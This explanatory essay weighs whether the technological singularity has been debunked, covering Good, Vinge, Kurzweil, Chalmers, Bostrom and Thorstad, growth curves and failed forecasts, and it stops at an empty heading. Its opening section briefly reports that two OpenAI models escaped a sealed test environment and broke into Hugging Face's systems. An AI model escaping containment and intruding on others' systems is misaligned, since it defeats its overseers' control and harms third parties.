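# Has the Technological Singularity Been Debunked? What Is Scientific and What Is Philosophical in the Dispute

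## What the singularity claim says and who calls it debunked

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological progress, usually in machine intelligence, accelerates until human affairs change beyond prediction or control. A handful of mathematicians first discussed the idea in the mid-twentieth century, and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later popularized it. Some critics call it false, others meaningless, and others a religious belief about computers. Its defenders treat it as an open hypothesis about how fast machines could improve themselves.

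The argument changed in 2026, when several heads of technology companies announced that the singularity had arrived. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on the *Relentless* podcast on 25 July, "We are now, like, in the singularity." According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), he meant that AI could now improve itself and that the resulting progress might be hard to control. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Elon Musk also declared that the singularity was here, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026). Kahn's *Welcome to the singularity* (2026) collected similar statements. The founders of the payments company Stripe told their investors that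 the world had entered the singularity on 1 January, while Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, said humanity was only "in the foothills". Most of these people sell AI, so their statements are weak evidence that the singularity has arrived.

The scholars Riemer and Peter (2026) replied the same month, in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, that Altman was wrong and that the question of whether a human or a model is more intelligent "does not compute".

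### A word from mathematics and physics

Critics of the technological singularity do not dispute the singularities of mathematics and physics, which are well-established concepts. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula breaks down, as 1/x does at zero. In physics, it is the centre of a black hole, where the equations give an infinite density.

Writers on technology borrowed the word "singularity." Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for a London think tank called the Sapience Project, thinks they took it from black holes rather than mathematics. A black hole is surrounded by an event horizon, a boundary past which no outside observer can see. In this metaphor, people living before the singularity cannot see what comes after it.

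*Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, defines a singularity as infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time. Hutter used a separate term, intelligence explosion, for a rapid rise of intelligence to far beyond the human level. He wrote that the laws of physics will probably prevent a singularity in the strict sense, because they limit how much computing a given amount of matter can do. But present computers are so far from those limits that a machine civilisation could make the world unrecognisable without exceeding them. The objection that nothing real ever becomes infinite is therefore a good argument against a strict singularity, but it doesn't apply to an intelligence explosion.

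### How the claim grew

The oldest version of the claim is about accelerating technological progress, not superhuman machines. In *John von Neumann* (1958), an obituary of his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology. This progress seemed to them to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Vinge later pointed out that von Neumann still appeared to be thinking of ordinary progress.

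In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, those could design better ones still, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. This process, in which each generation of AI helps to build a more capable successor, is now called recursive self-improvement.

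Most of Good's short argument is hard to fault, but the last step needs a premise that he did not supply. A machine's ability to design a better one does not determine how much better the new machine will be or how long the work will take. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, the successor manages a further 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every machine improves on its predecessor, as Good requires, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. The explosion depends on the size and speed of the steps, and most of the serious argument since 1965 has been about those.

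Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, combined von Neumann's idea of accelerating progress with Good's idea of intelligent machines. Vinge argued that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, progress will speed up, including progress in making still more intelligent entities. Vinge also made unpredictability central, describing the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded". Vinge, also a novelist, had already encountered this problem in science fiction, where writers trying to extrapolate honestly found that they could no longer imagine the future a few decades out.

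Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) turned the idea into a bestseller with a timetable and gave people a different role, in which they would merge with their machines. "We will extend our minds many millions-fold by 2045," Kurzweil writes in a later book, quoted in The New Republic's *The Prophet*. Altman's version is milder still. In a 2025 blog post called "The Gentle Singularity", as Quiroz-Gutierrez recounts, Altman described a gradual change in which people get used to each new ability of AI. Kurzweil expected an unmistakable break, but on Altman's account daily life can still feel normal while the singularity is under way. That makes it much easier to announce that the singularity has begun.

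### What the versions have in common

Eden had been gathering accounts of the singularity since 2009, first at conferences and then as an editor of a volume of essays in which a critic answered each contribution. The contributors disagreed about causes and dates, and even about whether the singularity was an event or a period. Eden concluded all the same that every careful account combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Acceleration means that some quantity grows faster and faster. Discontinuity means a turning point in history, beyond which earlier experience is a poor guide. Superintelligence means a mind so far above the human level that an IQ score would tell us nothing about it. (The definition in the volume of essays had left superintelligence out, Eden explains, because the editors took it as implied.)

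Accounts that share these elements can still differ widely. What accelerates is intelligence in Good's account, the computing power that a dollar buys in Kurzweil's, and economic output in the economist Robin Hanson's. The turning point may take hours in some accounts and decades in others. A person can also accept some of the elements and reject others. Eden's example is the physicist Eric Chaisson, who expects both acceleration and superintelligence but counts as a critic of the singularity because he denies the discontinuity. He argues that on a cosmic scale one more step in complexity need not matter more than the earlier ones.

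The announcements of 2026 look weak by this measure. Clark (2026), in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, defines the singularity as AI raising the pace of science and technology until humans struggle to keep up. Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, quoted Vinge to the economists in support. But Vinge considered superhuman intellect essential to the singularity, and without it there would be only "a glut of technical riches". Science that moves so fast that humans struggle to keep up would satisfy Clark's definition but could fall well short of Vinge's. Kahn's verdict that whether we are in the singularity "may be a matter of interpretation" is fair as long as the speakers choose their own definitions.

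Versions of the claim also differ on whether machines surpass people or people become superhuman themselves. Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, close links between brains and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He called the human routes intelligence amplification and suspected that they were much easier than building an AI from scratch, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems. Hutter doubted that the human and machine routes would stay separate, because a biological brain has a fixed capacity. In a brain with computer parts, only those parts can keep growing, so the person eventually becomes mostly machine.

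The difference matters because, as Eden observes, writers on the machine version often describe a catastrophe, while writers on the human version usually describe a paradise. Journalists mix the two up, and Eden's examples include a 2015 *Ars Technica* article that set out to debunk myths about AI. An argument against brain implants does not show that software cannot improve itself, and Altman and Clark were talking about software.

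### Four kinds of growth

Everyone in the dispute agrees that AI has been improving quickly, but they disagree about the shape of the curve of that improvement. Four shapes come up repeatedly.

Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor every year, so its doubling time stays constant. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. An S-curve, or logistic curve, looks exponential at first, then levels off at a ceiling.

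Hutter gives a standard example of hyperbolic growth from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that machines as capable as human researchers take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so they do the next two years' worth of work in one year. The doublings after that take six months, then three months, and so on. In years, the total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4. After *t* years the speed is 4/(4 − *t*) times its starting value. At year four the formula divides by zero, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. The table compares this example with the other kinds of growth, with every quantity starting at 1 and reaching 2 after two years.

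| Kind of growth | Rule | Year 0 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 3.5 | Year 4 | Year 8 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | adds 0.5 a year | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| Exponential | doubles every two years | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Hyperbolic | each doubling takes half as long as the one before | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | infinite | none | none |
| S-curve | levels off at a ceiling of 10 | 1 | 2 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 7.4 | just under 10 |

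At year three the exponential and the S-curve differ by about 0.1, and machine intelligence is so hard to measure that hardly anyone could tell them apart. By year eight the exponential is twice the S-curve, and by year twenty it is a hundred times the S-curve. A few years of rapid progress are therefore compatible with growth that continues and with growth that stops.

The philosopher David Thorstad points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that "accelerating growth" is ambiguous. In exponential growth, the amount added each year increases, but the percentage growth rate stays constant. Exponential growth can also be slow. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. Most models of an intelligence explosion are hyperbolic for this reason. Thorstad cites one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold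 by 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18. Exponential improvement in AI would be impressive, but it would fall well short of the growth Bostrom's model requires.

### Refuted, unsupported or untestable

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. "By 2045 machines will design better computers than any human team can" is falsifiable, because we can check in 2045. "Machines will do so some day" is not. Such a machine would confirm the claim, but however many years pass without one, it could still arrive later. Vinge did try to describe what we should see if no singularity was coming. Computer hardware would stop improving, because the design work would become too complicated to automate, and nothing would ever "wake up".

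Critics of the singularity call the claim refuted, unsupported, or untestable. A claim is refuted if the evidence contradicts it. It is unsupported if the evidence does not justify believing it, though it may turn out to be true. It is untestable if no evidence could bear on it.

No single statement can be both refuted and untestable, because refuting a statement takes contrary evidence, which an untestable statement cannot have. Critics who use both words must have different statements in mind, perhaps a dated forecast that failed and a vaguer prophecy that nobody could check. They can reasonably object to both, but the forecast's failure and the prophecy's vagueness are separate objections, each of which applies to only one of the statements. "Unsupported" is easier to combine with either "refuted" or "untestable", and it is also the easiest of the three criticisms to overturn, since new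 evidence may be enough.

Critics often word their claims more strongly than their arguments support. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann's essay *Singular Simplicity* (2008) appeared under a line calling the story of the singularity "sweeping, dramatic, simple--and wrong". In Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, the science journalist John Horgan compared believers to smart and accomplished Catholics and Buddhists, whose faith "doesn't make resurrection or reincarnation any more credible". His point is that the support of clever people proves little, which leaves open whether they are right.

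Thorstad writes that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", but adds in brackets that others may disagree, and acknowledges in the same article that "a nontrivial minority" of AI researchers endorse the hypothesis. Thorstad argues that its growth assumptions lack support, without trying to prove it false, and says that the reasons for doubt do not make it physically impossible. Thorstad called the assumptions "scientifically implausible" in the abstract of the working paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), but "undersupported" in the journal version, which fits the argument better.

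Eden had come to nearly the opposite conclusion in 2016, that the debate "hasn't ended; it has barely begun". Eden granted that some versions of the singularity were implausible or incoherent, but thought that many of the attacks addressed film plots about malevolent robots rising up rather than what the researchers wrote. As an editor of the essays, Eden had an interest in keeping the subject open. But readers can check the complaint that people attack a version nobody careful defends, and it still has some force.

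Thorstad's side has a matching complaint. One topic of his interview on the podcast Into AI Safety, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, is why defenders "keep backpedaling to weaker versions when challenged". The definitions partly support this complaint. Thorstad's target is the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, and a co-author replied to such sceptics in *rebooting the singularity*. Its abstract describes the hypothesis as being about "a period of rapid technological progress" after AI systems become able to contribute to AI research. Both sides could be right, since progress can be rapid without intelligence growing a thousandfold. Evidence that AI is speeding up research would support the hypothesis as Davidson and his co-author define it, but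 would do little to establish the one Thorstad attacks.

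## Expired dates and curves that failed

Several versions of the singularity claim specified a date or a curve. Some of the dates have passed, one of them in November 2026, and waiting for the date is the simplest way to refute a forecast. Critics who call the singularity debunked have their strongest case here.

### Infinitely many people by 13 November 2026

In November 1960 *Science* published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois. They wrote that human population would approach infinity on that date if it kept growing as it had for the past two thousand years. The forecast did not involve machines, but it described a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, and its reasoning resembles Good's argument for an intelligence explosion.

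Suppose a population of *N* grows at a rate *a*, so that it gains *aN* members a year. Among fruit flies in a bottle, *a* falls as *N* rises, because the flies compete for food, and the population follows an S-curve up to a ceiling. Von Foerster and his co-authors thought that people were different because they communicate and cooperate. A larger human population may therefore be better at overcoming hazards and feeding itself, and then *a* rises with *N*. In *News just in* (2026), the mathematician Sarah Hart, whom the BBC asked about the paper the day before the date, explains the difference by saying that people have an advantage over bacteria because they can think.

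The authors made *a* proportional to *N* raised to the power 1/*k*. The population is then

*N* = *K* / (*t*₀ − *t*)^*k*

where *t* is the year and *t*₀ is doomsday. They fitted this to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and got *K* = 179 billion, *k* = 0.99 and *t*₀ = 2026.87. Since *k* is so close to 1, the formula amounts to dividing 179 billion by the number of years left. The population doubles whenever half the remaining time has gone, just as computing speed does in Yudkowsky's example. (The paper gives the doubling time as 0.445 of the time left, but its own constants give 0.50.)

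The precise day was a joke. The decimal .87 corresponds to mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The paper's stated margin of error was five and a half years either way.

The table sets the formula's values for 1 January of four years beside the actual population, rounded from United Nations estimates.

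| Year | Formula | Actual population | Yearly growth the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 1994 | 5.6 billion | 5.6 billion | 3.0% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% |
| 2025 | 96 billion | 8.2 billion | 53% |

The formula forecast population well for more than thirty years. The historian Alan MacEachern writes in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026) that the population began to fall behind the forecast around 1993. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994. The two accounts barely conflict, since the curves crossed at about that time. By 2025 the forecast was twelve times the actual population. Even with doomsday moved to 2032, the latest date the margin of error allows, and the other constants unchanged,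 the formula gives 25 billion people for 2025, three times the actual number.

The formula had gone wrong well before 1993, but the error was not yet visible in the population totals. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that population growth peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper came out. The formula required growth to reach 2% a year by 1977 and keep rising, but actual growth had fallen below 2% by then. Because the population had grown faster than the formula required during the 1960s, the total did not fall below the curve until the 1990s. Growth was about 1.2% a year at the start of the 2000s and 0.8% in 2025, according to DataReportal's *Digital 2026*. The growth rate is therefore a better test of a claim of accelerating growth than the total, which can stay on the curve for years after the acceleration has stopped.

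### Which part of the mechanism broke

Von Foerster and his co-authors were right about food. They argued that technology had kept up with population for a hundred generations and would do so for at least three more, while many people at the time expected famine to stop population growth. But the number of births changed, and Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not accounted for couples deciding to have smaller families.

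That is a little unfair to the paper. Its last page calls for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady, which would have to roughly halve the birth rate, to slightly more than two children per family. The authors expected this to be extraordinarily difficult, and mentioned legislation and heavy taxes on large families. MacEachern notes that the global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, and in most countries parents brought that about without such taxes.

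The authors probably never believed in the date. Luis Rocha, a complex-systems researcher who discussed the paper with von Foerster, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that it was tongue-in-cheek. On his account, von Foerster wanted to show that past data are a poor guide to systems that can regulate themselves, and to persuade people to act before the planet's limits forced a change. The forecast also held only "if" population went on growing as before. Strictly speaking, events refuted that assumption rather than the forecast itself, but the assumption matters for the singularity because every forecast that extends a curve makes a similar one.

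Thorstad calls projecting continued hyperbolic population growth a "Malthusian mistake" and warns that rapid growth often slows down. The population curve now looks like an S, or a hump. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects that the population will peak at 10.6 billion in 2092 and then decline.

In the feedback loop of the 1960 argument, more people produced better technology, and better technology supported more people. The second link broke because people who could afford more children had fewer. In an intelligence explosion, the corresponding link runs from better technology to more or better machine researchers. That link does not depend on how many children people choose to have, but it does require money for chips and electricity, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. The population case is good evidence that a feedback loop can fit two thousand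 years of data and then fail at a link that few people were worried about. It is much weaker evidence about whether or where a loop in AI research would fail.

The paper also calculated that Charlemagne, given the formula and the population figures of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, and Napoleon to within 30. Its own margin, in 1960, was about ten years. These margins measured only how well the data fixed the curve's constants. They assumed that the curve was the right one, though their shrinking made the estimates seem to be closing in on a real event.

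### Henry Adams's square roots

The American historian Henry Adams made a similar forecast half a century earlier. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), he extrapolated in 1904 from the doubling of coal extraction to a general "Law of Acceleration", which he later extended to thought. His forecast of 1909 was that, no later than 2025, a graph of the pace of technology would look like "a straight line to infinity".

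To get his dates, Adams supposed that a mechanical phase of history had lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, and that the length of each later phase in years would be the square root of the length of the one before. An electric phase of about 17 years would then end in 1917, and a last phase of about four years would bring thought to its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted 400 years instead, the next two would last 20 and about four and a half years, and the limit would come around 2025.

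Both dates have passed without a vertical line, and the rule was unsound because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. The square root of 300 years is about 17 years, but the same period counted as 3,600 months gives 60 months, or five years. Had Adams counted in months, he would have predicted a different date for the end of history. Even if the singularity arrived in 2026, as Altman holds, Adams came close only by luck.

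### Vinge's forecast, part by part

Vinge's 1993 forecast is harder to judge because its parts have different deadlines. He said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005, and it didn't. He also wrote, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" (quoted in Walsh, 2016, *The Singularity May Never Be Near*). That part fell due in 2023. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* treats 2023 as a date for the singularity itself, and on that reading Vinge was wrong.

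Vinge, however, predicted only that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, which they could have without yet having used them. If somebody builds a superhuman machine in 2029 by enlarging the kind of system that existed in 2023, his defenders will say that the means existed on time, but the prediction will have been wrong if nobody ever builds one. So the forecast failed in 2023 as most readers understood it, while its literal claim remains undecided, which is a weakness in how it was worded.

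The remaining part of the prediction is that the human era would end "shortly after". Vinge also said he would be surprised if the event came later than 2030. That date is still four years away, and a later event would not strictly refute him, since he said only that it would surprise him.

Popular Science lists Vinge among several forecasters whose predictions about AI failed. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research and later a Nobel laureate, predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, said in 1970 that human-level machine intelligence was three to eight years away. The article concludes that Vinge and Kurzweil are repeating this mistake.

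These refutations are a good reason to distrust the next confident date, but they show less about what machines will eventually do. Simon's chess prediction was off by thirty years, but computers did beat the champion, and a critic in 1967 would not have been justified in concluding that they never would. The article's optimism about the limits of AI has also dated. It quotes technologist Ramez Naam as saying that the field was producing only better specialized systems.

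### Kurzweil's dates and his record

Kurzweil predicts that computers will match and then exceed human intelligence by 2029, and that the singularity will follow in 2045. These are his two main dates, and people often confuse them. Neither has arrived, so nobody can yet say that either forecast has failed.

Machines could match or exceed human intelligence without setting off a singularity. Walsh, a computer scientist, wrote in 2016 that he expected superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years, and in the same article gave several reasons to doubt that runaway growth would follow. Kurzweil could be right that human-level machines will arrive in 2029 and still be wrong about a singularity in 2045.

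Kurzweil's main dates are still ahead, so people have graded his earlier predictions. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted what the world would be like in 2009, 2019 and other years. He graded his own predictions for 2009 and found 127 out of 147, or 86%, entirely or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the same set to volunteers, who split roughly evenly between true and false in their verdicts. When he repeated the exercise with the 2019 predictions, the volunteers judged most of them false. One of them was that people would rarely use paper books or documents.

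The gap between Kurzweil's score of 86% and the outside score of about half comes largely from vague predictions. If he predicted that a device would be common, and it is on sale but few people own one, the prediction could be counted as right or wrong, and a forecaster and an outside judge will tend to choose differently. The outside scores are the better guide, though volunteers recruited online are not ideal judges either. Those scores suggest that Kurzweil's forecasts got worse the further ahead he looked, which should lower confidence in his prediction for 2045 more than in his prediction for 2029.

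### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil derives his dates from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which he developed from the steady improvement of computer chips. As Fisher and Severini explain it, each technology grows exponentially for a while and then levels off in an S-curve. A new technology then takes over, building on the last, and its S-curve is steeper. Together, this "cascade of S-curves" makes up continuing exponential growth. Kurzweil's law therefore predicts that any one kind of chip will level off, so the levelling-off is not evidence against it.

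He then extends the law to the whole history of the universe, from the first chemical structures through life, brains and technology to the singularity. His evidence for this longer trend is a set of plots, with logarithmic scales on both axes, showing how long ago each milestone happened and how long the next one took to arrive. The points lie close to a straight line that runs down towards the present.

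A line like that is easier to get than it looks. In a list of events from 1,000, 100, ten and one years ago, each gap is 90% of the time that then remained until today, so the points make a perfectly straight line. If the pattern continued, infinitely many milestones would have to occur by today. The line comes from measuring time backwards from the present and listing recent events more densely than distant ones, as almost everyone does, not from the events themselves. A historian in 1800 with the same habits could have drawn the same line pointing at 1800. Kurzweil took his milestones from many different lists, which protects him against the charge of picking them to suit the theory but not against a bias that all the compilers share.

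Von Foerster's population curve could be clearly refuted because everyone agrees how to count people. Intelligence has no natural unit, and Walsh notes that exponential growth on one scale is linear growth on a logarithmic one. A curve for intelligence, or for the complexity of the universe, is harder to refute because its author can change the measure when a decade of data doesn't fit.

### Modis and the ceiling nobody can see

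Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who had collected some of the milestones Kurzweil used, drew the opposite conclusion from them. He argued that an S-curve fits such data as well as an exponential does, so the rate of change could be about to peak and decline.

An S-curve looks like an exponential curve early on because its growth rate falls only slightly at first. The rate at any moment is the original rate multiplied by (1 − *N*/*M*), where *N* is the present size and *M* the ceiling. A quantity at 1% of its ceiling therefore grows only 1% more slowly than it would with no ceiling, for example at 9.9% a year instead of 10%.

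Early data also don't show how high the ceiling is. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and at first doubles every two years. After six years it stands at 8 if it has no ceiling, at 7.9 if the ceiling is 1,000, and at 7.5 if the ceiling is 100. A forecaster whose measurements are good to within 10% cannot tell the three cases apart. After twenty years the figures are 1,024, 506 and 91, which are easy to distinguish, but by then a forecast is not much use.

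The same arithmetic also undermines forecasts of a ceiling, including one by Modis. He expected internet use to level off at around 72%, but in the United States it has passed 90%. An S-curve fitted before growth has clearly slowed can put the ceiling almost anywhere, and one fitted to a temporary slowdown will put it too low. Smartphones also raised internet use by reaching people who had never wanted a computer. This is the pattern Kurzweil describes, in which a new technology starts a new period of growth as the old one levels off.

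Kurzweil's answer to Modis is therefore fair, but he hasn't shown everything it requires. The cascade adds up to an exponential only if each new technology arrives before the old one stalls and then goes further. This has often happened with computers, but nothing guarantees that it will happen again. If the later steps get smaller, the cascade adds up to a larger S-curve instead. We can't tell from the milestone data which of these is correct. On this point, Modis has shown that Kurzweil's law lacks support, but not that it is false.

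### What a missed date refutes

A missed date refutes less of a forecast when moving the date would repair it, as it would have for Simon's chess forecast. A later date cannot repair the doomsday forecast by von Foerster and his co-authors, because their model required growth to speed up as the population rose, and growth has instead slowed for half a century. Their formula is therefore refuted as a description of modern population growth, along with its date.

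Like Simon's chess forecast, Good's rough date for an ultraintelligent machine was too optimistic. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, and nobody did. People quote this estimate less often than his argument that machines designing machines would lead to an intelligence explosion. That argument did not depend on the date. It lacks a premise about the size and speed of each improvement, a gap that existed before the deadline and remains.

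A long run of failed predictions is some reason for doubt. Shendruk compiled about 280 dated predictions of doomsday, beginning in the first century, and every one that has come due was wrong. The list could hardly show anything else, since a correct prediction would have left nobody to compile it. Most of the predictions also came from religious prophecy rather than from any model of technology, so they are little evidence about AI in particular. The failed predictions of Simon, Minsky and Good are a closer comparison. They justify distrusting dated forecasts of machine intelligence made decades ahead, and demanding better evidence from whoever makes the next one.

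In *The Doom Franchise* (2026), the computer scientist Benjamin Recht extends the comparison with population, likening forecasts of AI catastrophe to the 1970s computer models that projected overpopulation and collapse. But he also calls the AI forecasts "design documents, not forecasts", because companies are spending trillions of dollars to make much of what they describe come true. If he is right about that, the earlier failures are a weaker guide than they appear, because no one was raising money to make the 1960 forecast of an infinite population come true.

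## The argument that the growth assumptions lack support

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers tried to supply the premise missing from Good's argument, as did Bostrom in 2014. Thorstad argues that both attempts failed and that there are good reasons to expect this kind of growth to slow.

### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than any human. AI++, or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers expects AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. At each step, he assumes that no "defeater" intervenes, such as a disaster, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build the next machine.

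The first two steps rest on fairly ordinary considerations. The brain is a machine, which engineers should eventually be able to emulate, and they can probably improve on whatever method first produces AI, as they have with almost every other program. The last step, the explosion, depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10% more intelligent than its designer could then design one 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 49 steps, the latest machine would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. Chalmers needs the thesis to hold for only one kind of machine, and only until superintelligence arrives.

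If the thesis is true, it rules out a series in which each gain leads to a smaller one, such as 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%. Chalmers considered such diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, but his evidence against them was brief. He wrote that small differences in design ability seem to make large differences to what people design, and gave the example of Alan Turing, who designed a computer where an average human would have designed "nothing of importance".

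Chalmers also offered a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence, for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single thing. It needs an ability that amplifies itself, perhaps programming, and a second ability that people care about and that rises with the first. If better programmers can write programs that program even better, programming ability will grow explosively, and the other ability will rise with it. This version avoids defining intelligence, but it still assumes that the gains do not shrink.

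In a second article also called *The Singularity* (2012), Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on the first. He was mildly disappointed that none of them had focused on the proportionality thesis, since he thought the success of his argument might depend largely on it. He admitted that he had no conclusive argument for superintelligence. He also repeated a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences, in which a "superteacher" trains even better teachers, who do the same in turn, until there is a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone expects that to happen. A teacher who is 10% better does not reliably produce pupils who teach 10% better, and the pupils' brains have limits. Designing software may differ from teaching in both respects, but that claim needs evidence.

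### Bostrom's ratio

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom put the missing premise into an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort going into a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. If the system contributes to its own design, optimization power rises with its intelligence, and how fast its intelligence then grows depends on recalcitrance.

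Bostrom's illustration starts with a team whose constant effort doubles a system's ability every 18 months. Going from 2 to 4 adds twice as much as going from 1 to 2, so if the same effort achieves both in the same time, recalcitrance must have halved. Bostrom lets it go on falling in this way while the system joins in the work. Suppose that at month zero the system contributes as much as the team does, and call its intelligence at that moment 1. Its intelligence *I* after *t* months is then given by

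*I* / (1 + *I*) = ½ × 2^(*t*/18)

It doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at month 18, when the right-hand side reaches 1. The table shows what happens if recalcitrance behaves differently. In every row, the value starts at 1 and grows at the same rate at first.

| As intelligence rises, recalcitrance | 7.5 months | 18 months | 3 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| falls in inverse proportion (Bostrom) | 2.0 | infinite | none | none |
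| stays constant | 1.7 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 202 |
| rises in proportion | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 7.0 |

Benthall (2017) pointed out in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that growth is exponential if recalcitrance is constant and ends up roughly linear if recalcitrance rises. The same feedback loop operates in all three rows, so we can't tell from the loop alone which one we are in.

Bostrom offered the 18 months as an illustration, so it is unfair to criticise the figure as a prediction. According to *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a defence of Bostrom by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he called his equations "intended for illustration only" and expected the pattern to fail at the latest when the system approached the physical limits of information processing. But he did argue that the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years, and that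 argument depends on recalcitrance staying low.

### Do diminishing returns prevent an explosion?

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt such growth, and the best documented is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond that nobody restocks. People first catch the easily fooled fish near the surface. The remaining fish are shrewder and live deeper, so the wait between catches grows from minutes to days.

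Research has become less productive in several industries. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that research productivity in computer chips fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law, the doubling of transistors per chip about every two years, continued only because the industry kept adding labour and capital.

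Thorstad argues that machines would not escape the problem by being better researchers, because the difficulty lies in the problem itself, not in who works on it. He is right, but better drugs and wheat do not help researchers develop the next ones, whereas in an intelligence explosion the improved machines would do the research. The question is therefore whether their capacity for research would grow faster than the amount of research needed for each further improvement.

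Chips doubled about 21 times in those 43 years while research effort rose eighteen-fold, so each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. Suppose that the chips had done the research themselves, so that twice the computing power meant twice the research. Each doubling would then need 14% more research than the last, but the research would go twice as fast, so the doubling would take only 57% as long. In Yudkowsky's example, which had no diminishing returns, computing speed became infinite after four years. With the diminishing returns of the chip industry, that would take about four years and eight months.

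Nobody should take that as a forecast, because chips do not do all the research that improves them and factories take years to build. It does show that diminishing returns set a threshold for an explosion and don't rule one out. If each doubling needs more than twice the research of the last, growth slows down even with machines doing the work. If it needs less than twice, growth speeds up. (Researchers who try to measure this for AI software express the threshold as a number, *r*, with 1 as the dividing line.)

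A commenter made the same objection under *Summary*, a digest of Thorstad's paper on a forum for effective altruists. The commenter wrote that research output can grow faster than the difficulty of the research, even if every doubling is harder than the last. The commenter was criticizing one of Thorstad's blog posts and granted that the paper avoids the mistake. In the paper, Thorstad says only that diminishing productivity, compounded over many cycles, would exert "substantial downward pressure" on growth. That is true, but the chip industry shows that even an eighteen-fold fall in productivity might not be enough pressure.

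### Bottlenecks and physical limits

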